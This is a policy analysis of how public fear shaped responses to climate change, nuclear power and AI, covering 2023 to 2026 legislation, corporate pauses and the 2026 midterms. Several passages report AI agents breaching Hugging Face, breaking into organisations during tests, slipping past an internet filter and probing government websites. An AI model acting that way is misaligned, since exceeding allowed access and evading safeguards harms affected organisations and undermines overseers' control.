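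Jacobsen (2011), in *The Al Gore Effect*, tested whether *An Inconvenient Truth* led people to buy carbon offsets, which are payments for projects, such as planting trees, that are supposed to cancel out some of the buyer's emissions. He used records of 12,902 offsets sold by one American charity, which included the date and the buyer's postal code. He compared purchases in places within 10 miles of any of the 1,389 postal areas where a cinema had shown the film with purchases in places further away. In June and July 2006, the film's first two months on general release, purchases in the nearer places rose by 50 per cent relative to the others. By the third month the gap was back to normal, and there was little sign that the new buyers bought again when their one-year offsets ran out.

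This is much stronger evidence than a questionnaire, because people spent their own money and a comparison group faced the same national news. But the increase was small in absolute terms. Jacobsen's roughly 3,000 nearer places bought an average of 0.149 offsets a month each, so a 50 per cent increase comes to roughly 450 extra purchases over the two months, worth about $45,000 at around $100 each. The film took around $20 million at American cinemas over the same period. Other sellers would add to the total, and the film may have had effects that he could not measure. Jacobsen points out that if 2 per cent of an area's residents saw the film and each cut their electricity use by a tenth, the area's total would fall by 0.2 per cent, too little to detect.

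The offsets' benefit to the climate is also doubtful. Romm (2023), in *Are carbon offsets unscalable, unjust, and unfixable*, quotes a ProPublica analysis that gave the historic reliability of offsets "a solid F". Harding and Rapson (2018) found that households used 1 to 3 per cent more electricity after joining a programme that promised to offset the emissions from it. A warning that changes behaviour can still do little good if the action available to people doesn't work.

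### Nuclear power

Public fear had more obvious consequences for nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and burned, spreading fallout across much of Europe. After Chernobyl, the share of Finns with a positive opinion of nuclear energy fell from 35 to 22 per cent. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Italy had shut its last reactors by 1990. After three reactors melted down at Fukushima, Japan, in 2011, Germany's government closed its oldest reactors within days, months after extending their lives.

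In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) studied 34 countries that have had nuclear plants. Before Chernobyl, the average democracy among them added about one reactor a year. Afterwards the rate fell immediately to less than one every two years, and later to about zero.

They argue that competing industries used the public's fear. For a given member of Congress, donations from fossil fuel companies became associated with votes against nuclear power only after the accident. British MPs sponsored by miners' unions also became much more likely to speak against nuclear power, but not to raise other safety issues. The American result doesn't prove that the money changed votes, because companies may have given more to members who were already turning against nuclear power. Still, people who feared nuclear power had rich and organised allies, while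 climate campaigners had to fight many of those same companies.

#### The cost of fewer reactors

Some of the response to Chernobyl was useful. Engineers corrected design faults in other reactors of the same type, and governments promised to tell each other about accidents that could affect their neighbours. The dispute is about the reactors that were never built. Makarin and colleagues estimate that Chernobyl left the world with 389 fewer reactors. They use satellite data on air pollution to calculate that each additional plant saves an average of 816,058 years of life, because it replaces polluting fuels. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 318 million life years, 141 million of them in the United States. They warn that their estimate "should not be interpreted literally", and they could not calculate how many life years the world gained by having fewer reactors that might melt down.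 They did find that utilities kept old reactors running past their planned retirement, and that such reactors are more likely to have accidents.

Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) calls the conclusion almost certainly correct but describes the index behind the health figures as on the high side. It may be much too high. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* cites a National Research Council study, which estimated that replacing all 104 American reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands of additional deaths a year. Even if the whole American fleet had prevented 10,000 deaths a year, each costing ten years of life, it would have saved under 4 million life years in the 38 years after Chernobyl. For the country to have lost 141 million at that rate, it would have to have failed to build almost forty times as many reactors as it had. Coal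 plants were dirtier in the 1980s than in 2005, but hardly by enough to account for the difference.

The other weak point is the assumption that fear stopped construction. In *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, Koomey and Hultman show that American utilities placed their last reactor order in 1978, before either accident, and cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. About 40 per cent of all cancellations came before 1979. Growth in electricity demand slowed from about 7 per cent a year to about 3 per cent after the early 1970s, which left utilities with more power stations than they needed. Interest rates of about 20 per cent around 1980 also made borrowing very expensive for plants that would take years to build.

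This matters for the Chernobyl estimate because Makarin and colleagues count reactors when they start operating, many years after utilities order them. With no new orders after 1978, the American fleet would have stopped growing around the late 1980s even without Chernobyl, although orders might have resumed later if the accident hadn't happened. The American regulator concluded that Chernobyl required no immediate changes to its rules on reactor design or operation, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Why Is the US So Anxious to Unlearn the Lessons*.

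Poberejsky and Gex (2024) blame Three Mile Island for the American stagnation instead, and estimate that nuclear power could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths. Makarin and colleagues treat that accident as relatively minor and note that the number of American reactors kept rising after it. Part of the disagreement comes from the same delay between ordering a reactor and operating it. The two estimates can't be added together, because the researchers attribute much of the same missing construction to different accidents.

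The accident's effect is easier to identify in Germany, where it clearly prompted the government to shut working reactors. Makarin and colleagues cite a study by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, who found that Germany burned more fossil fuel as a result, at a social cost of three to eight billion euros a year. The critics are probably right that closing reactors out of fear did harm, at least where coal replaced them. The global totals are too uncertain to show how much harm.

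Fear did not permanently settle nuclear power policy either. Straight Arrow News' *40 years after Chernobyl, the US pushes nuclear power once again* reports that Donald Trump issued four orders in May 2025 to expand the industry and speed up licensing.

### How AI compares

People who feared nuclear war could picture Hiroshima, and those who feared reactors had seen Chernobyl on the news. Nothing comparable has happened with AI. But the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island changed American safety rules despite causing no confirmed deaths, so an AI accident might affect policy without killing many people. The climate case suggests that visible harm alone may not be enough, because floods and heatwaves have been on television for decades. Unlike a meltdown, which has a single place, date and obvious cause, they come gradually and also happen without climate change.

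AI is closer to nuclear weapons than to climate change in the number of parties who must agree. Two governments could have agreed on a nuclear freeze, and a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems. Nearly every country burns fossil fuels. But an AI agreement would be harder to verify by satellite than a nuclear freeze. Both sides in the Cold War could count missile silos in satellite images, but images of a large data centre can't show what the computers inside are training.

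Nuclear power was even easier for a worried public to stop, because a country could give it up without waiting for others to do the same. Reactors also need a site and a permit, which local opponents could try to block. Data centres can be opposed in the same way, but a town that rejects one is still exposed to the risks of whatever the company trains elsewhere, whereas rejecting a reactor removed the danger from that reactor.

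The commercial stakes in AI look more like those in climate change than those in nuclear power. Coal, oil and gas companies stood to gain when the public turned against reactors, but no industry of that size clearly profits if AI development slows down. Leading developers might welcome rules that burden smaller rivals, and some unions and publishers want limits of their own, but neither group has much reason to pay for a campaign against the most capable systems.

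The benefits lost by restricting AI could be as hard to see as the deaths from coal smoke. A patient who dies because nobody discovered a drug in time will not know that AI could have found it. A restriction could still be justified, since avoiding a catastrophe could be worth many such losses. But voters and politicians are unlikely to notice the losses, so a government can't rely on public pressure alone to learn when it has gone too far.

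## What governments and AI companies did as public concern grew

National concern about AI jumped in 2023 and has stayed almost level since, yet governments and companies changed course several times in those years. Steady concern can't explain when each decision was made, though officials might not have acted if nobody had been worried. Other possible causes are an accident, a warning from inside the industry, campaign money and the interests of a political party. The timing of a decision often makes one of these more likely than the others, and knowing who gained from it also helps identify the cause.

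### The first response and its reversal

When Sam Altman of OpenAI first testified before Congress in May 2023, less than two months after the pause letter, members had introduced only four measures on AI that year, none of which would have limited what a company could train. According to The Messenger's *Congress Is Falling Behind on AI*, one expressed concern, and the others dealt with the use of AI by the government, in political advertisements and in launching nuclear weapons.

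In July 2023, seven AI companies promised President Joe Biden that they would take voluntary safety measures. On 30 October, he signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. Two days later, Britain opened an international summit on AI safety. The United States and Britain also set up institutes to test frontier models.

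Too much happened at once to say what contributed most to the government's response. ChatGPT was less than a year old, Americans' concern had just risen sharply, and the heads of AI companies had recently signed the extinction statement. The use of an executive order rather than a law is easier to explain, because a president can issue an order alone, while a law needs majorities in both chambers of Congress.

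An executive order is also easy for a later president to undo. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican platform had promised the repeal, and the public had not become less worried, so party politics explains it much better than public opinion does. But the American testing institute survived as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a voluntary basis, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

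### The states

Several states passed their own laws. According to Tam's *United States*, a California law has obliged large developers since January 2026 to make their safety plans public and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act follows a year later, and from 2028 Illinois will require an independent audit every year. Connecticut passed a narrower law on whistleblowers and internal reporting of risks.

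A few legislators were responsible for much of this. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote California's law after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his stricter bill in 2024. Several large developers had opposed that bill, which would have required them to be able to shut their models down. The law Newsom signed a year later mostly requires disclosure. In New York, Assemblyman Alex Bores co-wrote the RAISE Act. Both men pursued this legislation even though AI was not a top issue for voters.

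Public approval probably made these laws easier to sign, but it can't explain why these four states acted and others didn't, unless residents of the four were unusually worried. All four had Democratic legislatures, which suggests party mattered, although Republican states have also regulated AI, particularly to protect children. The difference between Wiener's two bills fits the idea of quiet politics, in which companies have the most influence over details that few voters follow.

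In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state laws on AI and to consider withholding money from the states that had them. The technology industry welcomed the order, but governors and lawmakers from both parties objected (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, insisted that his state would keep regulating AI. By May 2026 the Commerce Department's review of state laws had stalled (National Law Review, *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*). Even with the president's support, companies that wanted one national rule couldn't easily remove the state laws.

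The same administration was by then considering a much stricter policy. Previews of Anthropic's Mythos model had raised fears about how quickly attackers could exploit software flaws. Officials discussed requiring government clearance before companies released certain frontier models, and Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared this to the approval of new drugs. The polls had hardly moved, so the new capability explains the shift better than public opinion does. By late November the administration was still relying mostly on voluntary safeguards, including a framework for government tests of models' cyber abilities.

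### Congress in 2026

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of a national AI law. It would have made large developers publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. It defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a model that helps make weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or acts harmfully without meaningful human oversight. This threshold is much lower than the mass death or lasting loss of control that campaigners warn about. In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models.

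Obernolte and colleagues introduced the safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents were behind the breach of Hugging Face. The bill's main ideas were already in the June draft, so the breach does not account for them.

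The breach more plausibly prompted the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on the same day. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. Companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill is a poor fit for the incident that may have prompted it.

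#### Why Congress did nothing in September

In May, most voters already considered federal action on AI urgent. In September, the heads of leading companies publicly called for slower development. Most members of Congress then left Washington until after the election. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills drawn from the June draft had cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor. The FRONTIER Act was with a different committee and had not had a hearing.

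WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) describes several obstacles to federal action. The Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, said that companies could slow down voluntarily and that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China. Hakeem Jeffries, who led the House Democrats, called for immediate action, but Democrats expected to control at least one chamber from January and seemed ready to wait. Republicans disagreed among themselves, and members of both parties disagreed about whether a federal law should override state laws.

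Party interest probably best explains the delay. If Democrats had passed a law in September, they would have had to share the credit and accept Republican terms on state laws, whereas in January they might write their own terms. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, blames the influence of technology lobbyists. Both explanations could be true, and a few months of inaction can't show which mattered more, because Congress is slow on almost every subject, even when large majorities want a change.

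In late September, the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Voters already cared about their electricity bills, and opposition to data centres had given them a local target.

#### The bill to ban superintelligence

That month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress created a federal agency to protect the public. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission and keep operating when a person tries to shut it down, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*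 (2026). Some frontier models can already do some of these things, so depending on how many criteria a system must meet, the ban could apply well before any AI outperforms humans at everything.

Sanders cites expert warnings to justify the bill. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he told the Senate in December that "many of the most knowledgeable people in the world" say nobody can control the technology. These warnings seem to have reached him directly rather than through public pressure. Public concern may have made the bill safer to introduce, and Steve Bannon, at the other end of the political spectrum, was also calling for restrictions. But a single senator can introduce a bill whatever the public thinks, so the bill is little evidence of how strong public demand was.

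#### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed an accord on AI safety with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. It relies mainly on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits, but leaves open the possibility of regulation later. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing".

Trump had been dismissing the danger earlier that month. Public concern was no higher than in the summer, so the warnings from inside the industry better explain the accord's timing. A large majority of Americans said they had followed news of the warnings, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. An accord let Trump respond before the vote without asking Congress for a law, and it gave the companies a say in their own obligations. Public concern may have made some response necessary, but the accord was far from what the public had asked for, since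 most people wanted government regulation and had little trust in AI leaders.

### What the companies did

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Two months later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate. He committed Anthropic to bringing in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

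The similar titles suggest that the letter influenced Amodei, or that both came out of the same conversations within the industry. But the Hugging Face breach also happened in July, and at the end of that month Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. The letter and these incidents came too close together to separate their effects by timing alone.

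Employees' influence is clearer in a decision by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, about a political donation. He had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections) that favors light federal regulation, and he planned to give the same amount again. The network then helped defeat Bores, the New York legislator, in a congressional primary in June. Brockman dropped the second donation amid "massive pushback" from OpenAI's staff, according to NDTV Profit. Employees have power that voters lack because a company will struggle to train its next model if its researchers leave for a rival.

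#### The pauses

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, for two weeks on models meant for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. By then it knew that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and it had said it couldn't rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the company's highest level of cyber risk. On 31 August Anthropic reported that it had stopped external cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

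OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access on the 20th and questioned an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run, and within days said it would pause all other training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests.

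The companies attributed the pauses to incidents and test results. That is weak evidence that public pressure wasn't the cause, since companies rarely admit to acting to protect their reputations. The timing is better evidence, because the pauses came within days or weeks of particular failures, after three years in which high public concern had produced nothing similar. But a company has more to lose from a failure when journalists, legislators and regulators are watching, so public concern may have made OpenAI more cautious after the breach than it would have been in 2022.

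The August pause may have changed little about what OpenAI built. The company resumed its largest run and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with limits on the model's cyber abilities. Shelving a finished model costs more than a pause, because the company gives up sales that a competitor may win. No law required these steps or prevents OpenAI from reversing them.

### Britain

British campaigners concentrated on persuading legislators. ControlAI briefed members of parliament individually, and by December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. The government had already seemed willing to regulate in July 2024, when it announced that it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. But its AI policy update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later, a parliamentary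 committee on human rights called for a broad AI bill and a single regulator.

The British government controls most of the parliamentary timetable, so a hundred sympathetic members can't bring in a law that ministers don't want to prioritise. Ministers wanted investment from AI companies and good relations with Washington, which probably made a bill less attractive once Trump had returned to office. Campaign money is a poor explanation for the delay, because British law strictly limits what outside groups may spend on general elections. Disagreement between the two chambers didn't cause it either, since no bill came before them.

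Campaigners who persuade legislators directly don't need mass awareness, but Britain shows that it matters which legislators they persuade. Convincing many backbenchers may have less effect than convincing the prime minister. ControlAI's briefings could still be useful if an incident forces the government to act, because the legislators it briefed would already know what to ask for.

### The midterm elections

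On 3 November 2026 the United States held its first national election since the breach and the September warnings. Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, a network that supports stricter AI rules, called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. The results show that opposing the industry did not greatly hurt candidates, but they provide much less evidence about whether fear of catastrophe changed how people voted.

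#### The exit polls

In NBC's exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor, Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Crowell & Moring describe the combined 56 per cent as answering about AI and data centres together. That figure would include both voters angry about their electricity bills and voters afraid of human extinction, and there is no way to tell from it how many were afraid of extinction.

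The figure also doesn't mean that AI had overtaken other issues, since voters could name more than one major factor. The economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher in the exit polls. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that data centres mattered to over half of voters but were not their most important issue.

Some voters were clearly worried about more than data centres. In an NBC poll, two thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. CBS found that people with this view opposed a data centre in their community, while those who expected AI to help were more open to one. Harm to society can include lost jobs or damage to children, so this question doesn't isolate concern about catastrophe either.

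Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* gives more direct evidence of motives, from an August survey of 1,000 Americans. It found that 65 per cent opposed having data centres in their community. Asked to explain their opposition in their own words, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent quality of life and 10 per cent utility costs. Another 13 per cent expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry. People afraid of catastrophe would mostly fall in this last group, which probably also includes many who dislike technology companies.

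The researchers found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. This fits their suggestion that the issue helped Democrats. But dislike of Trump could explain both the opposition and the voting plans, since people who have turned against him may also turn against the data centres he promotes.

#### The national swing

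The swing towards Democrats had strong causes other than AI. In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 people, roughly four in ten said they were voting to oppose Trump and just under two in ten to support him, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*. Most voters named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue. Democrats who campaigned against data centres would probably have gained votes that year without mentioning them.

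Democrats ended long Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia on platforms that included tough positions on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat after calling AI the most important issue of the election and proposing to ban superintelligence. He tied AI to jobs and affordability, according to Curi's *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (2026), so even his win does not show whether a message about extinction would win votes.

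A fairer test would be whether Democrats who campaigned on AI gained more votes relative to the previous election than Democrats in similar districts who did not campaign on it. Even this comparison would make the issue look more helpful to candidates than it was if they raised it mainly where they expected it to be popular.

#### The money

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Stricter AI rules | Light federal regulation |
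| Spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%), with two races still uncalled |

NDTV Profit published these figures shortly after the election. Amodei and other advocates of AI safety gave money to Public First, while the investor Marc Andreessen and other technology figures funded Leading the Future. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a separate tracker that counted only $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 congressional seats. The networks' own totals are larger, perhaps because they include state races and other costs.

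Leading the Future's 85 per cent win rate is less impressive than it looks because many of its candidates were in safe seats. If 38 of the 48 had been certain winners, the group could have reached 41 by winning three of the other ten races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed election filings shortly before the vote and found that contested general-election races had received only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending.

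Public First's lower win rate may reflect harder races rather than a less popular message. Neither network made AI the main subject of its advertising, so many voters who saw the advertisements would not have known that AI policy was at stake. In a tally of the closest races, most Republicans backed by either side of the AI dispute lost, which suggests that party explains the results better than AI money does.

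Leading the Future's spending also didn't reliably win it allies. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, but he later supported state rules that its funders opposed. The network's costliest failure in a competitive general election was in South Carolina, where it spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a heavily Republican state. A local argument about data centres may have added to the national swing in Andrews's favour, but one race isn't enough to establish that.

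#### The defeat of Alex Bores

The largest contest between the networks was the June Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

Industry money doesn't easily explain the defeat of the AI law's author, because his side spent almost twice as much. Voters didn't reject regulation either, since the candidate they chose also supported it. Other legislators may still have learned from the attack that writing such a law can bring millions of dollars in hostile advertising. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had sponsored Colorado's AI law, are more encouraging examples for them, because both won seats in Congress with help from Public First. Wiener's win is weaker evidence than Rutinel's, because his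 San Francisco seat was safe for any Democrat.

The primary also hurt the network on the winning side. It mobilised advocates of AI safety, and Brockman's withdrawal cost Leading the Future $25 million. In October Ron Conway, its only named Democratic funder, distanced himself from the group. Sledge suggests that this one race pushed the industry to keep a lower profile. The retreat to safe seats is consistent with that view, but backing candidates in safe seats is also a cheap way to gain access to people who are certain to be in Congress.

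#### The ballot measures

Voters expressed their views most clearly on data centres, approving restrictions in 40 of the 41 ballot measures that Stan and Talking Points Memo count. The restrictions include a 180-day moratorium in Maine and an outright ban in Ohio. Other tallies are slightly higher, and NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted for limits.

These votes avoid two problems with the congressional races. Voters could oppose a data centre without choosing a party, and most Republicans in the CBS exit poll did not want one nearby. The results also became policy without a legislature's approval. But opponents usually put such measures on the ballot where they expect to win, so the 98 per cent success rate overstates how well the measures would do nationwide. The measures also apply only to local construction. They might slow AI development if enough places adopted them, but a company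 can build elsewhere and train the same model.

Texas shows how public opposition can change a politician's position before an election. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, had said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". As the backlash grew, he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centres. Public concern explains this switch better than party loyalty or money, since Trump still supported the data centres and the industry wanted permits. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa anyway, and the campaign group Public Citizen found that the state had kept issuing some permits despite his pledge.

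Politicians may draw a stronger lesson from the election than the data support. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Biden, expects members of Congress to fear angry voters on AI more than they fear the industry's money. If they do, the midterms will affect policy whether or not concern about AI decided any race. But a senator who thinks her colleague lost his job over data centres has more reason to vote for measures that lower electricity bills than for tests of whether a model deceives its evaluators.

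### After the election

The new Congress will meet in January 2027 with Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A Senate bill usually needs 60 votes, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans to pass one. Overriding a Trump veto would take two thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need about 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

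The old Congress made the most progress on other subjects. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would direct the federal energy regulator to protect customers from costs related to data centres. The bill would also change federal permitting rules, so public anger about prices may not be the only reason so many senators supported it.

In the same month, both parties' leaders in the House supported adding tighter limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Worries about China had already produced several export bills. Public concern about AI escaping human control contributed little to the leaders' support.

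Legislators also prepared for January. More than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety, which plans to write bills and respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that states could keep stricter laws, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Lieu, the newly elected chair of the House Democratic Caucus, wanted his kill switch bill passed before the year ended. Jeffries had declined to rule out a special committee on AI, while some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own authority. AP reported that, as of 4 December, members still had no clear consensus on what to include in a final law.

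#### Whether any of this binds developers

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Could it stop a company from training or releasing a model? |
|---|---|---|
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Enacted, with start dates from 2026 to 2028 | No. They mainly require disclosure, incident reports or audits |
| White House accord | Signed but voluntary | No |
| Local limits on data centres | Approved by voters | No. They restrict buildings |
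| FRONTIER Act | Not passed | Yes, if the commerce secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not passed | Partly. The government could shut down covered systems after a serious incident |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not passed | Yes. It would pause advanced development until an agency exists |

No American law in the table that is in force or due to take effect limits what a developer may build. Congress passed AI provisions in the defence act of December 2025, but they concern how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI.

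The state laws can still change what companies do. California can fine a developer that breaks its own published safety plan. This gives companies a legal reason to run the safety tests they promise, but also a reason to promise less. Illinois's auditors may make empty promises easier to spot, but not before 2028.

The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the serious risks those models pose. The act also applies to American companies that sell in the EU. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT and the open letters, so the public warnings can't have started it. But they may have influenced the rules for general-purpose models, which European lawmakers added after ChatGPT made such systems famous.

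## How public warnings can do harm

Before they began building advanced AI, several founders of today's leading AI companies had heard that it could cause a catastrophe. If that drew them into the field, the warnings may have sped up the development of dangerous systems more than any law since 2023 has slowed it. Critics also blame public warnings for partisan deadlock, bad rules and violence, and some think warnings do the most harm when people believe them.

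### Recruiting the people who build it

Anyone who argues that superintelligence would be dangerous also implies that somebody could build it, and that it would matter more than any earlier invention. An ambitious reader with money may conclude that if somebody will build it anyway, he should build it first and more carefully.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* described the danger from advanced AI at length. Elon Musk recommended it that summer and Sam Altman early the next year, and in December 2015 they co-founded OpenAI with several others. According to Alton's *The end is nigh*, Altman has also called Eliezer Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) also credits Yudkowsky with inspiring a co-founder of DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and with helping to connect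 the company with Thiel, an investor. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted more attention to safety, and then started a competitor. The safety researcher Daniel Filan, quoted in Transformer, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might think something was going wrong.

Founders have a reason to exaggerate their wish to save humanity, because it sounds better than wanting to get rich. A private email is therefore better evidence of their motives than an interview. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that someone other than Google should develop it first. The email became public years later in a lawsuit between them.

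It is harder to say what would have happened without the warnings. Altman recalls that in 2014 people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to work on AGI, meaning AI about as capable as a human, according to Fortune (2025). In a field that small, one more well-funded company could make a large difference. But the main technical advances came from people who needed no warning to pursue them. Ilya Sutskever, later OpenAI's chief scientist, had helped create the image-recognition program AlexNet in 2012, and Google researchers published the design behind modern chatbots in 2017. Somebody would probably have scaled up these methods eventually. The warnings may have started the race a few years earlier, and they may also have produced developers who take the danger more seriously than others would have, but nobody knows which effect is larger.

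A video about AI risk is unlikely to recruit many founders now that the largest technology companies are already competing, but it could still influence governments. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the letter helped start the American bomb programme. An official who hears that superintelligence will give its owner power over everyone else has a similar reason to race. He has less reason to race if he hears that superintelligence would be powerful but that no owner could control it, and believes both claims.

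### Whether warnings advertise the product

A company that warns its product might end the world may mainly convince investors that the product is powerful. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who study the harms of language models, made a similar complaint about the 2023 pause letter, arguing that it fed the hype around AI. OpenAI had given critics an early example in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Journalists described the model as too dangerous to release, and OpenAI released it that November without obvious harm.

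The companies have gained from their warnings in other ways. Altman's remark to senators in 2023 that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong" helped make him someone legislators consulted. The remark carried little risk for him, because no strict law was close to passing. In 2024, several large developers opposed a California bill that would have imposed legal requirements to address some of these fears.

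The losses came later, when Bernie Sanders cited expert warnings to justify a ban on superintelligence and OpenAI gave up a planned release in 2026 because its model did not stay within its limits. A company that only wanted to look powerful could have found a less damaging way. Some of the industry's investors plainly don't regard the warnings as free advertising. Transformer reports that Marc Andreessen, who helped fund the campaign for light regulation, has dismissed efforts to communicate AI risk as "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money".

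The marketing objection explains some of the executives' 2023 statements better than it explains their companies' 2026 conduct. It doesn't apply to Yoshua Bengio or to a retired teacher who calls her senator, since neither has a model to sell. But an executive can sincerely believe a warning that also attracts investors, so evidence of sincerity doesn't fully answer the objection.

### When one party adopts the issue

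Most major laws in the United States need votes from both parties, so a campaign that wins over one party and repels the other may leave a bill further from passing than before. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, has described a nightmare in which Donald Trump says he wants to "Pause AI". His opponents would immediately find the phrase unsavoury, and some would start to identify with people who want faster development.

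Trump backed faster AI development, and liberals became much more likely than conservatives to worry that AI could end humanity. The timing suggests that the warnings were not the main cause of this gap. Concern rose by almost the same amount in both parties in 2023, the year of the first open letters, and most of the gap opened after Trump returned to office.

Campaigners could still make the division worse by choosing partisan allies. The essay *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* recommends reaching out to people in unions, churches and movements such as No Kings, which organises protests against Trump. No Kings could supply larger crowds than AI campaigners have ever attracted, but Republican legislators would then find it easier to treat AI safety as their opponents' cause.

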